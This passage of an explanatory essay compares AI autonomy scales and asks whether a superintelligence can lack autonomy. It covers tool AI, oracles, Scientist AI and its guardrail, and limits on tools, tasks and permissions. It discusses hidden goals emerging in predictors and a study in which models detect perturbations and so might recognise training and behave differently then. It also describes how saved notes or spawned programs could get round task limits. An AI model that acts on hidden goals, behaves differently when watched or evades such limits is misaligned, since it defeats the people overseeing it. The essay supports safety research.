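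Morris and colleagues use "unlock" in a fairly weak sense. A capability level unlocks a way of working if people could possibly, or would likely, deploy it successfully and adopt it at that level. U(c) is therefore a forecast about success, and people can still grant more autonomy than it indicates. Experienced users of Claude Code already let it act without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, although few people would rate the model behind it as an Exceptional AGI. The table doesn't settle whether these sessions fall short of Level 5 or whether people are granting more autonomy than is wise by its standard.

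Presgraves correctly objects that these levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, not the system's own capacity for self-direction. But that is an advantage for anyone who wants to know what people have permitted the system to do.

A better objection is that capability sometimes affects the autonomy ratings directly. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape when a scientist asks it to, which matches the description of a consultant. Yet protein folding is the example for Level 4, where the AI is supposed to lead. AlphaFold seems to be there because it is better than any scientist at the task, not because it directs anyone's research.

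### What happens if the top level assumes alignment

Morris and colleagues add that Level 5 implicitly requires a system that can act "in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and consult people when appropriate. By "aligned" they mean roughly that the system does what people intend. This requirement makes the top level different from the others, which describe only how people and the AI divide the work.

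Suppose a company gives a superintelligent system money, network access and complete freedom, and the system pursues a goal nobody intended. It has no human supervision, so it should be at Level 5. But Level 5 requires alignment, which the system lacks, and no lower level describes it either. A scale of autonomy should be able to rate this system, since it is the one people worry about most.

The assumption also fits awkwardly with the table, which lists misalignment as a risk that Level 5 introduces. If Level 5 systems are aligned by definition, they can't pose that risk. The most charitable reading is that designers must achieve alignment for Level 5 to work, and that misalignment is the result if they wrongly believe they have. On that reading, though, a system could outperform every human at every task and still not be ready for full autonomy, because it might not be aligned.

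It would be cleaner to define Level 5 by the absence of human involvement and to treat alignment as a separate condition for granting it. The scale would then describe how free a system is without implying that it deserves that freedom. The requirement to know when to consult people could also move into that condition, since a system that regularly stops to ask for help is not working without people.

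### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At Level 3, the user is a consultant and the AI does most of the work. "Consultant" has a different meaning in the scale by Morris and colleagues, where it describes the AI's role at Level 2.

To show that a developer can choose the level, they follow one request through all five. The agent has the same model and tools at every level, and the tools let it browse the web, operate other programs, run code and write documents. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

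At Level 1 the user is an operator and does the planning. For example, the user decides to start with a web search, and the agent suggests search terms. The agent summarizes reports on request, and when the user later opens a dataset in a code editor, it offers to complete lines of code. Microsoft Copilot works roughly this way.

At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two split the work. The user assigns the reading to the agent and handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it reports the problem, and the user tells it to skip the article. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

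At Level 3 the agent plans and carries out most of the project, consulting the user about which literature to explore and whether the references are reliable. The user can no longer take control and can only ask for changes. For example, the user might ask to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis, and the agent then removes the analysis from its plan.

At Level 4 the agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a site that requires a login, or when an action needs approval. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm the format it has picked, whereas a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

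At Level 5, the agent delivers a finished report from the original request. The user can read a log of its activity, but can affect what it does only by shutting it down with an emergency switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see possible exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for material so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

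This example is a thought experiment, so nobody measured how good the five reports were, but it shows that the same model and tools can be used with very different amounts of user involvement. It also shows why Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency. Taking away the agent's web browser would reduce its agency, while making it ask before each search would reduce its autonomy. A developer who wants to limit a powerful system can do either one without the other.

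The scale is less suitable for measuring human control because the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI. Suppose a company sets up one agent to do its accounts and another to give the orders and approve every payment. The accounting agent is at Level 4 because it has an approver, but no person takes part, so a regulator would be wrong to read "Level 4" as a sign of human oversight.

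### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its environment, and goal complexity is how well the agent can break down and balance difficult aims. They adapted their autonomy levels from SAE's. The "principal" in these levels is whoever directs the system.

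| Level | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single automated task, with direct oversight of everything else | Masters one task, such as one game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Works across domains that need different abilities |
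| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Works across most domains of human thinking |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Does all human cognitive tasks |

They rate four systems on these scales. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3 and 3. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 and 2, so it ranks above both language models in autonomy but below them in generality. These ratings show that the two rankings can differ, but four examples that the raters picked and judged themselves can't show how autonomy and generality are related in general.

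Efficacy is the most useful added dimension for grading a system that people keep from acting. It combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in, which can be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. The same model can have very different efficacy depending on its tools and surroundings, so this dimension captures much of what its affordances add. But taking affordances away does not guarantee low efficacy. An agent with a comprehensive impact in a mediated environment scores 4 out of 5, the same as the Waymo car. A superintelligence confined to answering questions could reach that score if people acted on its answers widely enough.

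Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider full autonomy desirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. A superintelligence's capabilities are by definition not significantly limited, so their view implies that nobody should give it full autonomy.

Their autonomy levels are less helpful for describing such a system, because they depend on which tasks it "can perform" without the principal, and "can" is as ambiguous here as in OpenAI's scale. A system that could do everything alone, but whose operator makes all the critical decisions, is at Level 5 if "can" means ability and at Level 3 if it means permission.

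### How the scales compare

Lassiter and Bent sort the recent scales by point of view. They describe Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as centered on the agent's task performance, Morris and colleagues' on the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues' on the user's role. They also report a simpler four-step scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which the system may only recommend, may act if a human approves, may act unless a human stops it, or may act with no human involved.

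| Scale | What it measures | Point of view | Can capability rise while the rating stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How far the computer takes over deciding and acting | The computer's | Yes |
| SAE | Who has to drive, and in what conditions | The driver's | Only partly, since Level 5 requires driving in all conditions |
| Morris and colleagues | How a person and an AI share the work | The AI's role | Mostly, but Level 5 also assumes alignment |
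| Feng and colleagues | How much user involvement the design calls for | The user's | Yes by definition, but not always in their proposed test |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Which tasks the system can do without its principal | The system's | Only partly, since doing more tasks alone raises the rating |
| OECD | Whether a human must approve or can stop an action | The human's | Yes |

The OECD's scale is the least detailed but probably the best for determining what a superintelligence is allowed to do. Evaluators can apply it by reading the approval rules, without testing the system. But it doesn't measure who makes the plan. A system that only makes recommendations could still design an entire national budget, and the people who adopted it might understand very little of it.

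### Why tests of autonomy often measure capability

Definitions separate autonomy from capability more cleanly than tests do. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Some researchers even define autonomy as a capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as the most complex class of tasks that an agent can complete from start to finish with acceptable reliability. This definition describes the capacity for autonomous work, so a more capable model gets a higher rating even if its operator approves every step.

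Feng and colleagues criticize the reliance on capability benchmarks and propose an "assisted evaluation". Testers choose a success threshold and run the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches the threshold, they rate it Level 5. If it doesn't, they let a user give approvals, as at Level 4, and run it again. They keep adding user involvement until the agent reaches the threshold, then assign it the level used in that round. The evaluation could also support the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues want third parties to issue.

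The problem is that an agent can need a user either because its developer restricts it or because its model is too weak to work alone. In an invented example, T is 80%. Agent A has a strong model but must wait for approval before it sends or buys anything. It completes 30% of the tasks alone and 95% once a user approves its actions. Agent B has a weaker model and can act without approval. It completes 60% alone and 85% when a user is available to reject its bad ideas. Both agents get Level 4, although B's developer hasn't restricted it.

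Now suppose both developers install a better model. Agent B reaches 85% by itself and moves up to Level 5, though its permissions haven't changed. Agent A still has to wait for approvals, so it stays at Level 4. Design therefore determines A's rating and capability determines B's, but readers can't tell from a rating alone which factor determined it.

Testers could separate the two by rerunning each agent with its approval requirements switched off, preferably in a closed environment. With the original models, Agent A would then complete about 95% alone and Agent B still only 60%. Reporting that result with a plain description of the permissions would be more informative than a single level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, rates the two separately.

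Other measures avoid capability benchmarks but have problems of their own. Testers can inspect an agent's code to see where it has to stop for a person, which is cheap and safe, but Feng and colleagues point out that this doesn't capture how users and agents actually interact. Among the metrics that Lassiter and Bent collect is the human intervention rate,

intervention rate = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

where N is the number of tasks and hᵢ is 1 if a supervisor had to step in during task i and 0 otherwise. If people stepped in on 20 tasks out of 100, the rate is 0.2. But it counts routine approvals together with corrections of mistakes, so it can fall because the agent has improved or because its operator has relaxed the rules. One would have to count approvals and corrections separately to know which.

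Even a perfect record of the rules might not show how much people are deciding. A user might work as an operator, in Feng and colleagues' sense, with an assistant that becomes better than any human at planning research. The user still chooses every step and the assistant only makes suggestions, but these are now nearly always better than the user's own ideas, so the user starts accepting all of them. By SAE's reasoning about inattentive drivers, the user is still the operator and the rating remains at Level 1. In practice, the assistant is now planning the work because of a rise in capability alone.

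## Can a system be superintelligent and still not autonomous?

The answer depends on what stops the system from acting alone. People may refuse it permission, it may lack the means, or it may have no goals to act on. Calling a superintelligence "not autonomous" could mean any of these, and the claim is much easier to defend in some cases than in others.

Suppose a shipping company owns a system that outperforms every human at every kind of mental work, including running shipping companies. The system might be able to book ships and sign contracts only after a manager approves each one. It might instead have no access to any account or network and only be able to print text for the staff. Or it might estimate the profit from any plan the staff describe but have no preference for profit over loss.

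### Lack of permission, means or goals

The manager's veto does not reduce the system's abilities, just as benching a batter does not reduce his ability to hit home runs. If capability means what a system could do, then a system can be superintelligent without permission to act.

It is hard to confirm that a particular system is superintelligent but not autonomous. Testers can't find out whether it could run a company for a year by watching it wait for approvals. They would have to turn the approvals off and leave it alone in a simulated company, so they can confirm that it is superhuman at long tasks only by giving it autonomy in some setting. METR's tests become unreliable beyond 16 hours, so people would probably infer this ability from much shorter work.

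The system that can only print text is a harder case. It can still book ships in the sense that a benched batter can still hit. But Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its tools, and in such a test it couldn't book anything. If superintelligence must include tasks that consist of long independent action, such as running a business for a year, then a system that can't act by definition isn't superintelligent, however well it reasons.

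One can reply that these tasks have a mental part and a practical part, and that the system could do all of the mental part. Each morning a clerk could type in the latest reports, and the system could print the day's decisions for the clerk to carry out. This reply is convincing for slow work, but it fails when the company has to act faster than the clerk can, for instance to stop a cyberattack within seconds. A system could probably fail at a few such tasks and still meet the definition by Morris and colleagues, but Bostrom's definition is stricter and allows fewer failures.

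It also matters whether the system ever had tools. If its owner has disconnected them, the system may have learned during training how suppliers and websites respond to its actions. A system that has only read about those responses might perform badly at first even with every tool it needs, so it may be unable to do the work even if people let it.

Definitions based on performance don't include goals, so a system without goals can count as superintelligent. A program that finds the cheapest route outperforms human planners whether or not it has any preference about costs. Whether anyone can build a general superintelligence without goals is an open question, and some people argue that systems trained to act will always be more intelligent than those that aren't.

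The absence of goals is the hardest of the three conditions to verify. An evaluator can read the approval rules and list the system's connections, but can't look up its goals in the same way. A system without goals can also still be autonomous. Like the scheduled reminder, a superintelligent predictor without goals could run continuously if somebody connected its outputs to machinery.

| What the system lacks | Can it be superintelligent? | What would make it autonomous? |
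|---|---|---|
| Permission | Yes, because it keeps abilities that it may not use | Switching off the approvals |
| Means of acting | Yes, if capability includes what it could do with tools; no, if it must complete long tasks by itself | Connecting it to tools and accounts |
| Goals | Yes by definition, but nobody has shown it in practice | Code that repeatedly asks it for the next step and carries that step out |

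### Tools, oracles and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The institute worked on the risks of advanced AI, and he thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but only displays them for the driver to follow or ignore.

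Karnofsky described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given its data, and then executes that action. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result instead, along with the likely consequences and other good options.

This design prevents autonomy by giving the program no means of acting on its results. It doesn't reduce capability because both programs do the same calculation, so a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by changing "display" to "execute". Karnofsky also thought it would be a mistake to describe such a program as wanting anything, but removing the final step doesn't show this.

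The design works best when calculation and action are easy to separate. Google Maps can calculate a route without acting because it already has the map. A modern coding agent finds out what works by running code and reading the errors, so it has to act to work out what to recommend. The two are also hard to separate in conversation, because displaying an answer is itself an action that affects the user.

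In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished four types of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad aims in the world. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom thus defines a tool by what happens inside it, whereas Karnofsky defines it by what it does with its results.

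An oracle can act only through its answers, but it could still have goals. A genie is not permitted to go beyond its current command, but it may be highly autonomous while carrying it out. A genie told to build a factory could work for years before waiting for its next instructions. Bostrom thought these types differed less in their ultimate power than in how people might control them, since someone could ask an oracle how to build the factory and then follow its instructions. He also doubted that a tool would remain free of goals, because a sufficiently powerful search for solutions might find plans that its designers never intended, or produce a process that itself behaves like an agent.

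Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a large collection of AI services instead of a single superintelligent machine. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources. When people plan a bridge, for example, one service might draft designs, another check them for weaknesses and another estimate the costs, while people choose among the options. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do any task people wanted.

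Drexler's proposal relies mainly on no single service having broad, long-term goals. Some services could still act on their own within their tasks. Whether the whole collection is autonomous depends on how people connect the services. If services request work from one another and no person reviews the results, a great deal could happen without human involvement, even though no part of the collection is a superintelligent agent.

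| Design | What it does | What limits its autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Displays the best action | No means of carrying it out |
| Bostrom's oracle | Answers questions | No means of acting except through answers |
| Bostrom's genie | Carries out one command at a time | No permission to go further |
| Bostrom's sovereign | Pursues broad aims in the world | Nothing |
| Bostrom's tool | Works like ordinary software | No goals |
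| Drexler's services | Divide all work into limited tasks | No broad goals in any single service |

### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Scientist AI is the most detailed recent design for a system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that the leading companies are building. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is now developing it.

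Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that previous work on oracles mostly focused on how to contain a superintelligence once it existed. They want instead to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" generates theories about what causes what, written as statements in ordinary or formal language. An "inference machine" then estimates the probability of an answer to a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

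The weights come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. If D is the data and Tᵢ is one of the theories, then

P(Tᵢ | D) = P(D | Tᵢ) P(Tᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Tⱼ) P(Tⱼ)

P(Tᵢ) is the theory's prior probability, before the system considers the data. It halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories start with an advantage. P(D | Tᵢ) measures how well the theory predicts the data. For a question X, the probability of the answer Y is

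P(Y | X, D) = Σᵢ P(Y | X, Tᵢ) P(Tᵢ | D)

Suppose an AI agent managing a reservoir proposes to open a gate fully, and its operators want to know whether this would flood the road below. The world model has three theories. Real theories would be much longer, but only the differences in length matter here.

| Theory | Length | Relative prior | P(data given theory) | Prior × fit | Weight | Chance of a flood |
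|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The channel carries all the water away | 10 bits | 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 50% | 1% |
| Some water backs up at a bridge | 11 bits | 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 30% | 5% |
| Silt at a bend has narrowed the channel | 13 bits | 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 20% | 60% |

The average is

0.50 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.14

The system therefore reports a 14% chance of a flood, whereas the most probable theory alone would have given 1%. Most of the estimated risk comes from the silt theory. That theory fits the data best but has the lowest weight, because its three extra bits make its prior one-eighth that of the simplest theory. Bengio and colleagues want a system to combine theories in this way because ordinary training often leads a model to commit to one of several explanations that fit equally well, which makes its predictions overconfident.

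New evidence changes the weights. Suppose a survey of the channel gives a result that had probability 0.8 under each of the first two theories but 0.1 under the silt theory. The weights then become about 61%, 36% and 3%, and the estimated chance of a flood falls to 4.2%.

No computer could list every theory about the world and average over all of them. Even a simple question can involve a huge number of possibilities. It is easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet after rain, but to infer rain from wet grass, one has to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a neural network to approximate the average. They compare this to Go, which has rules that fit on a page but takes a large network to play well. Like the rules of Go, the world model would be fairly compact, and it could generate as many artificial examples as the developers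 have the resources to train on.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the approximation would improve with more computing power and approach a single correct probability for each question. But that probability is correct only relative to the theories and the data. If the world model never generates the silt theory, more computing power for the inference machine won't reveal the danger. They compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where no one can be sure of finding every peak without visiting every point. They suggest including all existing scientific theories, so that the system at least doesn't miss what people already know.

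The system also has to learn from text written by people who lie, disagree or make mistakes. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", Scientist AI should learn that someone wrote it without assuming that it is true. The 2026 paper calls this "contextualization". Before training, a program would convert most text into records of who said what and when, and would state only things like measurements and proofs directly as facts. The system must consider the truth of each recorded claim as one possible reason why someone made it. This is supposed to let it learn about the world from what people write without learning to imitate them.

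### Which parts of agency it leaves out

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, very limited affordances and no goal-directedness.

Under their strict definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts images has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if its developers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs. A language model trained only to predict text has no goals of its own in this sense, but companies usually give it some when they then train it to follow instructions and please its users.

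By this definition, even a preference for safety is a goal, so the 2026 paper excludes any training that rewards the predictor for avoiding harm in the world. It leaves caution to separate code that people can inspect, which determines how the probabilities are used.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate a lack of affordances with the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no way to act on the world. Many people with the condition can still move their eyes, however, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking. A system that can only report probabilities also has a narrow channel to the world, and it could influence many people through it. Bengio and colleagues try to narrow the channel further by leaving the system no choice about its output. Each question should have one correct probability, and the system should report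 the best estimate of it.

They argue that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control. They constrain two because agency comes in degrees and safety measures can fail. If training leaves some trace of a goal, the restricted output gives the system less opportunity to pursue it. If somebody later connects the system to tools, its lack of goals still offers some protection.

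### Keeping goals from emerging

A developer can decide not to give a system goals and still end up with one that has them. A predictor that learned to maximize its accuracy over many years, for example, could do so by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues propose several measures against this in the 2025 paper:

- Developers train the system on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the effects of its answers. Training changes only the system's internal settings, so it cannot improve its score by changing the world.
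- Each question has only one correct probability. If a question assumes something impossible, the formula divides zero by zero and any answer is as good as any other. The system should reject such questions because a hidden goal could influence which answer it gives.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer. This prevents self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote.
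- The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over time.
- The prior penalizes theories that contain hidden agendas. Ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable, and any computation that goes into scheming is no longer available for making accurate predictions.

The last argument is the weakest because a short theory can produce complicated behavior. Go has short rules but complex play, and a compact theory might likewise describe a process that develops goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

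The 2026 paper develops the first measure into a condition called "consequence invariance". Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor based on what happens after people use them. For example, they couldn't release two versions and keep the one that led to better results. To let the predictor learn from events that followed its answers, they must add those events as ordinary observations to the data for a new training run. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training never favors some effects over others.

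Bengio and colleagues then give a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which would not limit the chance at all.

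They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly, in ways that fit together. They expect C to be small because consequence invariance removes any direct reason for training to favor such predictors.

The formula is much less controversial than these two expectations. If the errors were independent, a long series of them in the same direction would be extremely unlikely. But a single hidden goal could produce them all, and training would only have to create that one goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either appear in the system's written explanations or make its predictions measurably worse, though they concede that some of what a network has learned might never appear in its explanations.

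LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. In its summary of the work, LawZero adds that the argument depends on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of it.

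### A check on other systems' actions

Bengio and colleagues see three main uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists, checking the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and helping researchers find out whether they can build a safe superintelligent agent.

In science, the system could suggest experiments without carrying them out. It would look for ones likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is correct. In the reservoir example, a survey of the channel is useful because the silt theory predicts a different result from the other two. People would do the survey and add the results to the data.

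As a "guardrail", Scientist AI would check each action that another system proposes. It would generate the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. With a 5% threshold, it would stop the agent from opening the reservoir gate when the estimated risk was 14% and allow it after the survey reduced the estimate to 4.2%.

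Checking whether an action violates at least one interpretation of a rule is stricter than averaging the chance of violation across interpretations. Suppose the rule is to avoid endangering the public, and it is unclear whether this includes damage to an empty road. An action might have a 2% chance of violating the narrow interpretation and a 14% chance of violating the broad one. If both interpretations are equally plausible, the average is 8%, but the chance of violating at least one is 14% or more.

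The 2026 version instead measures how much giving an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer. If the chance of a flood is 1% without the answer and 14% with it, the odds rise about sixteenfold. This prevents the guardrail from blocking an answer because of a disaster that would probably happen anyway.

The 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, since a more capable agent might find actions whose dangers the guardrail can't recognize. A superintelligent agent would therefore need a superintelligent guardrail, which would screen large numbers of actions. The guardrail would have no goals, but it would be highly autonomous in the sense of running unattended. Someone who wanted a superintelligence that never acts without human involvement could not use it this way.

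People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. A program could query it for what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and repeat the process. The combined system would then be an agent pursuing a goal, even though the predictor itself had none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen the queries and answers, as well as laws and security measures to prevent misuse.

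### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero does not appear to have published a test of a working Scientist AI by late 2026. Its website still described LawZero as "developing" the system, and Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* also described it as under construction.

LawZero started in June 2025 and had roughly 40 staff a year later, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for more researchers and computing power. The funding may let LawZero test its ideas at a much larger scale, but it is not evidence that the design works.

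In a LawZero study of existing language models, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by masking part of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish masking from noise after seeing a few examples. Developers have used this kind of masking in training, so a model might be able to use it to recognize that it is being trained. This matters for safety because the model could then behave differently in training than in use. The study didn't test Scientist AI.

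Researchers have tested some of the underlying methods on a small scale. They have trained neural networks to generate causal theories with roughly the right probabilities, but only in narrow domains and with theories short enough for networks far smaller than the leading AI models to handle. Nobody has shown that these methods work for theories about the world in general. The 2026 paper lists the requirements for contextualization but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind its safety case.

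The first product will probably be quite different from the full design. Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, and that it has not decided what it will eventually sell. The 2025 paper proposes building such a guardrail in the short term by adapting an existing language model. It also argues that a model that has learned to imitate people may imitate their goals, so its long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch. An early guardrail could work well and still provide little evidence that a superintelligence can operate without goals.

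LawZero is also working on "agentic extensions", larger systems that would use the predictor to take actions. LawZero would put the ability to act into separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail to block risky steps. If this succeeds, the predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the whole system's autonomy would depend on the tools and permissions people gave it.

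## How can limits be placed on what a capable system carries out?

A shipping company whose AI system outperforms all its staff can keep the system from running the business alone in several ways. The company can withhold tools, set bounds on each task, have staff carry out the system's proposals, require approval for some actions, or rely on people to stop the system when something goes wrong. Developers can also train a system to search less hard for the plan that scores best. Each limit fails under different conditions, so it makes sense to combine them.

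### Restricting tools and access

A system without a particular tool can't directly cause harm that requires that tool, whatever its goals or mistakes. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) grade systems by "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect. Other authors use "affordances" for a similar idea. At Level 1, a model works only on text that someone gives it. At Level 2, it has safe local tools, such as a sealed-off environment for running code. At Level 3, it can read outside sources but can't change them. At Level 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and at Level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

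Operators can also "fence" a tool, which means leaving it available but blocking some of its uses. The shipping company might let the system book ships only with approved carriers and for at most $50,000. Safin and Balta put this check inside the tool, so the tool rejects a forbidden booking even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

Fencing doesn't prevent harmful uses of permitted tools, including combinations nobody considered. A system that can read customer files and send email can leak the files, although neither tool could do so alone. Fencing also works only if the operator knows every way the system can act and the fence has no bugs. It is hard to assume there are no bugs if the system is a much better programmer than whoever wrote the fence.

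Safin and Balta think a read-only system can run unattended even under strict rules. Their example is a system that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings for officials. It can't alter any record, so they consider the risk of a consequential wrong action minimal. Their view is plausible for today's systems, but a superintelligent one could still influence officials through its briefings.

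### Bounding the task

The company could tell the system to plan next month's routes from Rotterdam, using at most two hours and $200 of computing, and then stop. These limits prevent endless loops and open-ended projects, and make it harder for a system to accumulate resources. They also help make systems more reliable. In one ExxonMobil system, engineers limited each component to three or four reasoning steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains.

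A fast system can do a lot within a short time limit. A program that sends ten messages a second can send 72,000 in two hours, so a company would do better to limit the number of messages. The company also has to control what carries over from one task to the next. If the system can save notes or start other programs, a later session can continue a project that the limits were supposed to end.

Budget limits depend on people being able to predict how much harm a system could do with a given amount of money and time. People have some experience of what an employee can do with $200 and an afternoon, but none of what a superintelligence could do with the same resources. Limits on scope have a similar problem, because an instruction such as "make the Rotterdam routes more profitable" could cover almost any action.

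### Proposing without executing

Karnofsky's tool AI only displays its recommendations, but a company can apply the same idea to only some actions. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which the system writes to a draft and leaves the official record unchanged. A person or another step in the process then commits or discards the draft. This makes an otherwise hard-to-undo change easy to undo. If the record-keeping software doesn't support drafts, engineers can add a separate layer for them, though this slows the work.

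If only people can put a system's proposals into effect, the limit works only as well as their judgment, because they may still choose a harmful proposal. An experienced manager can probably spot a badly planned route, but may miss a flaw in a plan for the whole fleet.

### How ExxonMobil decides what a system may do

ExxonMobil's framework, *Separating Capability from Permission*, sets out a procedure for choosing among these limits. It rates a system's technical capability from C1 to C5 and its allowed autonomy from A1 to A5.

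| Level | Technical capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognizes patterns and returns results | Does a single limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Carries out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse each action or a way to limit the damage |
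| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
| 5 | Runs entire operations, monitoring and adapting | Makes decisions within policies that people set in advance |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Reviewers assess the system's capability. This sets a ceiling on its autonomy, so a C4 system can have A4 at most.
2. They use the company's risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They consider the possible consequences, whether people could reverse them, and who would be accountable.
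3. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level of autonomy.
4. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company does not deploy the system and its developers have to redesign it.

One of the two deployed examples is a data-engineering system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends the work to specialized agents, which find a gap, read the logs to work out its cause and start a job to fill it. Each specialized agent is only at C3, but reviewers rated the whole system C4 because together the agents can turn a general goal into a series of tasks. It fell short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor and adapt itself.

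The company limits this system to A3, so a person supervises the work and approves consequential actions. An unchecked repair job could corrupt other data, waste computing power or introduce unnoticed errors. The reviewers considered A3 safe enough because people can compare the results with the true data and reverse the repairs. The company could also lower the system to A2 without reassessing its capability. At A2, the system would recommend repairs for people to make.

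The reasoning about reversibility is a little too optimistic. A person can reverse a bad repair only after noticing it, and silent errors are one of the risks ExxonMobil lists. If engineers have already based a drilling decision on the corrupted data, restoring the data won't undo the decision.

The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company holds it at A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can independently check its conclusions against known answers, and installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo. The framework relies on engineers to catch bad recommendations. This is reasonable while they know more about oil wells than the system does, but the check would be much weaker if the system knew more.

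The paper concludes from these two cases that its framework manages risk effectively. They show that a company can, in practice, permit a system to do less than it is capable of. They are weaker evidence about safety, because neither compares the harm a system caused at its chosen level with the harm it would have caused one level higher.

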